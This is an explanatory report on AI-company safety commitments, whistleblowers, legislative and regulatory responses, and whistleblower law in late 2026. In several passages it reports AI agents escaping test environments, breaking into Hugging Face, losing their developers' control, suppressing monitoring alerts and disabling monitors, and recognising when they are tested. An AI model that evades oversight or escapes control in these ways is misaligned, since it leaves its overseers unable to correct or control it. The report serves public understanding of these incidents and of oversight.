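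He also announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone, mainly delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security around the model's weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

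Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The release pause holds back finished models, unlike the six-week delay, which postpones a model that Anthropic has not yet trained. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the two as one measure.

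Finally, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models' capabilities. Amodei called this an experiment.

OpenAI had taken a similar step in August, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It halted training of its latest models for two weeks and then resumed under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times. Both companies had also paused some evaluations over the summer, after their models broke out of test environments. Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators on the day of Amodei's first essay, and in October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

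These measures weaken the claim that a company can do nothing alone. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one developer would only change who led, and in February it had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. By November it thought a delay of at least six weeks was worthwhile. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said the company would stop only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

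### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Its model implies that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the forecasters think this is slightly too low.

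Six weeks is 42 days, so on this estimate Anthropic makes up about 95% of the delay. This is probably because it has postponed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods, so the run starts later but produces a better model than it would have in November.

Both descriptions of the delay could be accurate. If a rival is three months behind, Anthropic loses a lot by giving up half of its lead, but the world gains very little extra time.

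However, the estimate does not measure what Anthropic said the delay was for. If thieves would have stolen the model under the old security but cannot under the new, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day as they would have without it. To judge this, outsiders will need to know what improved between November and January, which Anthropic has not yet published.

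The 14-day wait looks more useful for slowing AI development, because it applies to every new frontier model instead of happening once. The AI Futures Project expects that if the wait stayed in force throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every incremental improvement, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

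These figures are all medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants far more than Amodei proposes. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement.

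### What the companies are bound to do

The table sets out what each promise amounted to by early December 2026.

| What the company or its leaders said | What was binding | What had happened by December 2026 | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should help build tools for pacing AI (July) | Nothing | Amodei had outlined possible legislation | Anyone |
| Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (September) | A public promise, with no penalty for breaking it | METR had access and had published two assessments | METR, though Anthropic can redact some of its evidence |
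| OpenAI will admit embedded evaluators (September) | A public promise, with no penalty for breaking it | OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts | The evaluators, once they have access |
| Anthropic will delay pretraining by at least six weeks (November) | Nothing; Anthropic can change the date | The delay was under way | Staff, and probably the embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic will hold back new models until its misuse filters improve (November) | Nothing; Anthropic judges when they are good enough | Anthropic said that it had pushed back some launches | Outsiders can see release dates but not the reasons for them |
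| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using new models to improve later ones (November) | Nothing; it is an experiment | Anthropic had adopted the wait but published no results | Staff, and probably the embedded evaluators |

So agreeing with the warning did change Anthropic's practices within three months. Before September, it had no embedded evaluators and had not announced a delay of this kind. But it can reverse all of these measures on its own.

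Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework, and the newest version took effect on 8 July, before either essay. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time. Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Until the new measures are formalised, a researcher who saw a colleague use a new model for capabilities research on the fifth day of the 14-day wait would have seen a public promise broken, but the whistleblowing policy probably wouldn't cover it. The company could easily fix this by adding the wait to the policy.

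The embedded evaluators partly fill the gap, because they can speak to employees directly and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. They could be useful to a worried researcher who does not want to go to the press, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would treat such a conversation as authorised. OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak over his contacts with METR shows why employees would want written authorisation first.

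### Whether Anthropic's agreement can be trusted

The political commentator Dave Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and nothing has happened since to prove him wrong. He also argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

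Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill lack that power. Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at the company if they earn much less than the staff beside them, and to be paid by somebody with an interest in Anthropic if they earn the same. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron, which failed to stop the fraud there.

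METR disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which is some evidence against this, but it did so in the first month of the arrangement, when Anthropic had the most to lose from a quarrel. Karpf's broader charge, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, seems too strong. In September, Amodei called for governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer, and in November he called for government power to block unsafe models.

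On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made a more direct attack by organising a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to their newsletter. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

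Such a mixed group could agree on the statement because it accuses Anthropic of inconsistency, and people can make that accusation whether or not they believe the company's warnings. Coxon's complaint was similar. Showing that Anthropic's tests are good doesn't answer either one, because both are about whether to build the technology at all.

Amodei's answer is what he calls the Race to the Top. A company that builds carefully can publish safety methods for others to adopt, and its good practices attract staff, which pushes rivals to copy those practices. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for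 its mission.

Altman's same-day promise of embedded evaluators fits this account, though OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure people after the Hugging Face incident.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that a company in the lead also makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are woefully inadequate, as he believes, the first race would not make up for the second.

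Mowshowitz also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could delay for longer than six weeks and keep some of its influence even after a rival overtook it.

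## How the press, lawmakers and regulators react

Anthropic can reverse everything it promised after Jacob Coxon's resignation, and OpenAI can leave its critics' questions unanswered, unless someone outside the companies can compel them to do otherwise. Reporters can publish an insider's claim but can't make a company respond to it. Some lawmakers can issue subpoenas, but most can only request information. Regulators and state prosecutors can demand documents, but only about conduct covered by the laws they enforce, and much of what AI insiders fear is legal.

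### How reporters check a claim

Claims about a company are easiest to check when there is a document. Reuters obtained Meta's chatbot guidelines in 2025, and Meta confirmed they were real when asked. OpenAI had trouble disputing Kelsey Piper's reporting on its exit agreements because she had documents with Sam Altman's signature.

Many insiders have no documents to support their account, or cannot safely share them, so reporters often rely on unnamed sources. Readers then can't tell whether a source saw the events or merely resents the company. Reporters can help by explaining how many sources gave the same account and where others differed, as Kahn did in reporting on the Superalignment team's computing power.

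Later events can also support an unnamed source's claims. On 15 October 2026, Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) notes that most of the details came from one person familiar with the matter, who also said that the agency planned to make executives testify. Eleven days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026), so the source evidently knew the agency's plans.

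In Coxon's case, reporters could quote named people instead of relying on unnamed sources. Coxon had written that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone, and within a day Evan Hubinger agreed under his own name. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years", according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). A few people are a small sample of a large company, but their statements confirm that some of its staff hold this belief, which is about as much as a reporter could establish by making calls.

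### Alarm, marketing and motive

Much of the early coverage treated the warning as an alarm. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) took its headline from Hubinger's post, though the article was mostly about how lawmakers had responded. Such a headline is weak because "could" would be just as accurate if the chance were one in a million. Hubinger's own estimate, above 10% within a decade, is far more informative.

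Other people suspected marketing. A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Coxon anticipated the suspicion and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt."

Deutscher quotes the investor and researcher Azeem Azhar, who wrote that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk had better appear in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it lists its shares. The filing did warn of "existential risks to humanity", according to a report linked in The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

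But the fact that Anthropic listed extinction as a risk is only weak evidence that its executives take the idea seriously. Investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers tend to include everything they can think of. Leaving extinction out would have been good evidence that the executives did not take it seriously.

The marketing theory also fits companies better than it fits an employee who resigns. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because none of his equity had vested.

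The title of that article could be misread. Coxon gave up shares that he would have received if he had stayed, not shares he already owned. He said he had worked at Anthropic for four months, while some reports say only six weeks, but he would have owned none of its shares either way. All this rests on his own account, which Anthropic could easily have contradicted but does not appear to have.

If talk of dangerously powerful AI raises the value of every AI company, he could still have profited through his OpenAI shares. But this seems a far-fetched reason to resign, since he could have had shares in both companies if he had stayed a little longer.

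Some writers examined his politics instead. Two days later, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that the story had become "a Lot More Complicated". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards AGI and has little patience with people who expect it to kill everyone, gave the most detailed account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026).

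Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear of AI is heartfelt, but argues that it began before he worked at a frontier developer. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology". The next year, by Goertzel's account, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation that is a major funder of effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good with the available time and money, and part of it regards AI as one of the greatest dangers to future generations. Goertzel took the figure from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and admits that public records no longer seem to confirm it.

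This history matters somewhat. People give an insider's warning extra weight because they assume that something the insider saw at the company caused it. If Coxon already held the same view in 2021, his resignation is weaker evidence of what he found at OpenAI and Anthropic. But three years of building these systems might have reassured him, and they did not.

A more damaging claim appeared on 24 September. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, reposted a report by Pirate Wires that Coxon's interviews had been booked by DEY., a public relations firm that represents several prominent people who warn about AI. Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organisation. Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources, one of whom it described as having direct knowledge, so its claim deserves the same caution as an unnamed insider's claim about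 a company. Coxon could also have started working with the firm after he made the statement.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, went further and suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). Even if Coxon planned the publicity carefully, this would not show that he was insincere, because someone who gives up a career to warn the public would want the public to hear the warning.

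An insider's motives matter most when people have only the insider's word for a claim. For a few hours, they had only Coxon's word that senior researchers were privately afraid, until Hubinger agreed with him. Coxon's motives have almost no bearing on the arguments about what a self-improving AI would do, because other people can assess those without trusting him.

### Why documents force corrections and forecasts usually do not

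Meta deleted the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and OpenAI began to release former employees from their non-disparagement clauses within days of Piper's first report. In both cases the company could not dispute the wording and had specific text to delete, and readers needed no technical training to see what was wrong.

Newspapers have very little evidence with which to judge a forecast of catastrophe. Nobody would be left to report a catastrophe that killed everyone, and years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 10% over the next ten years, spread evenly, another puts it at 0.1%, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. The first expert's forecast implies a 99% chance of no catastrophe in the first year, and the second's implies 99.99%. If that year passes without a catastrophe, the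 reader's confidence in the first expert should fall from 50% to 49.8%. After ten such years, it should still be 47%.

Anthropic can agree with Coxon's forecast or ignore it, with little risk that events will soon embarrass the company. Reporters can do more with insiders' narrower claims. For example, Coxon told Mills that models knowing they are being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Developers could measure how often this happens and publish the figure, and reporters could keep asking for it.

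### What legislators did

| Event | Questions | Bills | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate hearing, September 2024 | Senators questioned four witnesses | None directly | None |
| Calls for new rules in Congress, September 2026 | Few; members mostly made statements | One new bill, and fresh attention for older ones | None |
| New York City Council hearing, 5 October 2026 | The council called five companies as well as former insiders | Three proposals, already under consideration | None by the day of the hearing |
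| House Democrats' letter to Sam Altman, 29 October 2026 | 11 sets, with answers due by 13 November | None | None; the letter has no legal force |

In 2024, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley led a Judiciary subcommittee hearing with AI insiders. The witnesses were William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in 2021; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta. Saunders testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. OpenAI's records could have confirmed or refuted this claim. The hearing usefully put it on the public record but did not oblige OpenAI to act on it. Hawley was among the sponsors of a whistleblower bill the following year.

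Coxon's resignation drew a broader reaction than earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, according to Reuters, including from lawmakers who seldom take part in debates about AI. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

Several of the proposals predated the resignation. Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a bill he had already introduced, requiring developers to build a "kill switch" into any AI system. Senator Ted Cruz said on television that he was working with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Coxon seems to have drawn more attention to these bills without changing their contents much.

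Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the clearest new proposal, announcing that they would try to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September, and it had not become law by November, according to the magazine Reason.

Solender found no sign that House Republican leaders considered the matter urgent. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and the Speaker's plans for that time included a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about tackling AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Some also wanted a select committee on AI, which Senator Ruben Gallego proposed publicly and Lieu proposed privately.

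A senior Democrat on one committee, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." In this lawmaker's experience, people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a select committee because it would save their staff the time of learning about AI. That is a sensible division of labour, but it also suggests that the lawmaker rejected the forecast before anyone in their office had studied it.

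Campaigners tried to turn the alarm into enforceable requirements. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opens *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026) with Coxon's resignation, but bases most of his case on the Hugging Face incident. He wants companies to report serious incidents during internal training and testing and to preserve the logs. He also wants binding standards for risky internal tests and guaranteed access for independent auditors working with government examiners. Under such rules, an employee who saw a model escape could compare the event with the company's report, instead of having to persuade people that the future is dangerous.

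Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, and Coxon confirmed that he would do so on 5 October at her request. The council also expected Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, to testify.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Meta had already agreed. When SpaceX's AI unit did not respond, the council subpoenaed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta chose people who work on policy, while Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Council members therefore had a chance to put an insider's technical claim to someone who could have checked it.

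The three proposals before the council would give whistleblowers a share of penalties, let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances, and require outside validation of some systems before anyone deploys them in the city. The council was already considering all three before Coxon testified, so his testimony did not prompt them, though it could have affected their chances of passing.

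The letter from House Democrats has the clearest connection to insiders. Casar and 19 colleagues wrote to Altman about the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom they called "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

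Some of those questions concern a more specific account of the dismissals than OpenAI has given publicly. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages make that claim difficult for either side to test.

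The lawmakers also raised the warnings about weak monitoring that the two employees had given executives months before the Hugging Face attack. They complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. One advantage of asking in writing is that the reply can be checked against later evidence, as happened here when a newspaper reported the e-mails.

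On the same day as the letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. The result lends some support to the two employees because it suggests that better monitoring was possible, although an attack is easier to catch when the monitors' designers already know about it.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to the 11 sets of questions. The twenty signatories belonged to the minority party in the House and could not issue a subpoena by themselves.

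### The case against the warnings

The Trump administration rejected the warnings almost entirely. On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

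The slogan has a reasonable argument behind it. If many of the people who fear AI belong to one movement, read the same writers and receive money from the same foundations, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Effective altruists have funded AI safety work for years, and Scribner notes that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement, though Dario Amodei has never called himself a member. But "hoax" implies that people are inventing the fear, and nothing in this argument supports that. The argument also doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, which happened regardless of what anyone believed.

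Officials also make the competition argument on behalf of the country, arguing that the safety movement's approach would let China overtake the United States. The argument is in one respect weaker coming from a government than from a company. A company can fairly say that it has no power over its rivals, but the US government can bind every American developer by law, restrict China's access to chips and negotiate with Beijing. Officials who cite the race could be expected to explain why none of these measures would create room for more caution.

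Sacks's main charge is that the companies want regulation because it would protect them. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Regulation can protect large companies because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, and 20% for one earning $100 million. Amodei's proposals are for frontier developers, so most start-ups would avoid the cost at first, but any that tried to catch up would face it at the worst time.

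This is a good reason for lawmakers to get advice from people outside the leading companies when they write the rules. It doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. It is also hard to apply to Coxon, who had left the industry.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made a different complaint in a letter to Amodei on 5 October. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reports that Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and quoted Coxon and Hubinger, as well as Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Moreno said he could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Investors were then discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue.

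The risk of extinction gives investors no reason to choose other shares over Anthropic's, because if AI kills everyone, every asset will be worthless. The ethical question is much harder to answer. Moreno had noticed the same inconsistency that led Coxon to resign, but while Coxon wanted the companies to stop racing, Moreno wanted Amodei to talk less about extinction and more about national security.

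### Bodies that can demand answers

The FTC confirmed in early October that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. These demands work much like subpoenas. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, but if the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a court to enforce it.

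Each demand reportedly ran to more than 50 pages. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and details of privacy policies. The marketing materials are relevant because the FTC's authority here is over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can compare what a company told customers about safety with the company's own records. It is not well placed to judge Coxon's complaint that building superintelligence is reckless.

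OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", Stanciuc reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). A demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives followed on 26 October, when the company was pitching its shares to investors.

None of this coverage links the inquiry to an insider's report. Axios connected it to the series of safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* placed it in the context of "mounting public concerns" about frontier models. Coxon probably added to those concerns, but so did the incidents, and the order of events doesn't establish which prompted the agency to act.

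California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blames the Hugging Face attack on that lack of safeguards. According to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

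Bonta's most striking allegation is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two totals might use different definitions of an incident, and OpenAI will have a chance to explain them. But if they are comparable, the public had heard about no more than a third of the cases. An insider could have disclosed this at great personal risk. The state instead got the figure from OpenAI through legal compulsion, after Bonta's office served the company with a subpoena on 30 September.

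Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, require the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 50 or so undisclosed incidents once against both defendants, the total would be about $250,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The required changes could matter more than either sum, because they would bind OpenAI in a way that no safety promise has so far.

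OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The point about other labs could help OpenAI if it shows that the company was as careful as its competitors, but it could also hurt, because OpenAI could have foreseen a problem that every lab had identified.

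No report of the lawsuit names an insider as its source. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, but the coverage does not say that he means the two employees' e-mails, and the phrase could equally refer to earlier incidents in testing. The evidence that Boone describes comes from OpenAI itself and includes its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

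The White House chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

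The accord has no reported link to an insider's warning either. Koch and his co-authors did connect the two subjects, but as critics, using the OpenAI dismissals to argue that companies should not police themselves. An auditor hired by the company could still help a worried employee if staff may speak to the auditor without permission and the auditor can report to someone outside the company. The January standards could require both conditions.

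## What whistleblower law protects, and the dispute over extending it

In the United States, whether a company can lawfully fire an employee for taking a safety warning to an auditor, a prosecutor or a reporter depends on where the employee works and what they report. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that no single federal law protects whistleblowers. Federal law mostly protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's is an exception.

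### How a protection statute works

Whistleblower laws do not stop a company from dismissing a whistleblower. They stop it from dismissing someone because of a report that meets certain conditions, which vary from law to law. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Whom does the law cover?
2. Which claims count?
3. Who may receive the report?
4. How does the employee prove retaliation?
5. What does an employee who wins receive?

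A report is protected only if it meets all of the law's conditions on who is covered, what is reported and who receives it. A researcher who reports a real danger to the wrong person gets no protection, and neither does a contractor if the law covers only employees. The employee usually doesn't have to be correct, though, because most modern statutes require only a reasonable belief.

Companies rarely write down that they are firing someone for complaining, so the rules on proof matter a great deal. Under both California's AI law and the main federal proposal, the employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. It need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That standard is higher than "more likely than not" but lower than the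 "beyond reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial.

Suppose a researcher annoys a manager by reporting a danger to a prosecutor. A month later the manager discovers that the researcher once forwarded a confidential file to a friend, and fires the researcher. The court finds that the report contributed to the decision, but also thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired anyone who forwarded that file. Under the ordinary civil standard, the company would win. Under the statutes' "clear and convincing" standard, it would lose, because although the statutes don't set a percentage, 60% would almost certainly fall short.

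This arrangement makes the company prove how it has treated comparable breaches, which is the subject it knows most about. A company that has always dismissed people for forwarding files can bring its records to court, but one that has usually given a warning will find the second stage very difficult.

### Whom and what California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created the main AI-specific whistleblower protection in force in the United States, a chapter of the state's Labor Code that took effect in January 2026. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

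The California law protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities would probably qualify. A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon probably would not, even though he might notice a danger just as early. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

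A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. The more demanding is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

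- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The employee can report a risk before anyone is hurt. But the words "single incident" exclude harms that build up slowly across many users. If a chatbot worsened the mental health of thousands of people in separate conversations, no single incident would come near the threshold. The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which may matter for staff working on military contracts.

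The other problem that covered employees can report is a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. So a company that breaks a promise in its framework breaks the law, and a covered employee can report this without showing that anyone is in danger.

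That partly fills the gap Bullock and Arnold identified in 2025, because their hypothetical company that misdescribed its test results would probably be breaking California law today. But the protection depends on what the company's framework says, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

Employees outside the safety teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. According to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, an explanatory guide, the statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of federal, state or local rules. It also protects employees whom the employer suspects of having reported a breach or being about to report one. SB 53 expressly preserves these rights. A product engineer who reports that the company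 lied about a safety test is therefore protected, but neither statute protects an engineer who reports a grave danger that breaks no law.

### Recipients, channels and remedies in California

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits the press, outside evaluators, the public, and California's Office of Emergency Services, even though the law requires that office to accept incident reports from members of the public. The general statute would cover an employee who reported a violation to the office, because it protects disclosures to any government agency. But an employee reporting a danger that breaks no law would be safer writing to the attorney general.

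Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. OpenAI's published policy does not commit the company to monthly updates on safety concerns. Officers and directors must see the reports at least quarterly, except that a report need not be shown to an officer or director accused in it. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel.

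SB 53 bans both retaliation for these disclosures and contracts that prevent them. It would not by itself ban a promise never to criticise the company in a newspaper.

An employee who sues can ask for a temporary order before trial, for example to block a dismissal. The judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could matter more than money to somebody whose shares are about to vest. A winning employee can recover legal fees, but the chapter sets no formula for lost pay and leaves other compensation to other state laws. Under the general statute, a company can face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation (according to Shouse Law), which is a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

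California does not appear to have changed these provisions in its 2026 session. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognised system of independent AI audits. Through these audits, more outsiders may soon see how developers work, but SB 53 would not cover those outsiders.

No court appears to have ruled on the whistleblower chapter yet. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees have used the chapter. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports, which should give the first real evidence of how much it is used.

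### The EU rules and the reporting tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The directive protects a wider group than SB 53, including contractors, suppliers and former staff, and its burden of proof is more favourable to employees. If someone shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes that the two are linked, and the employer must justify its action on other grounds. National law determines the compensation.

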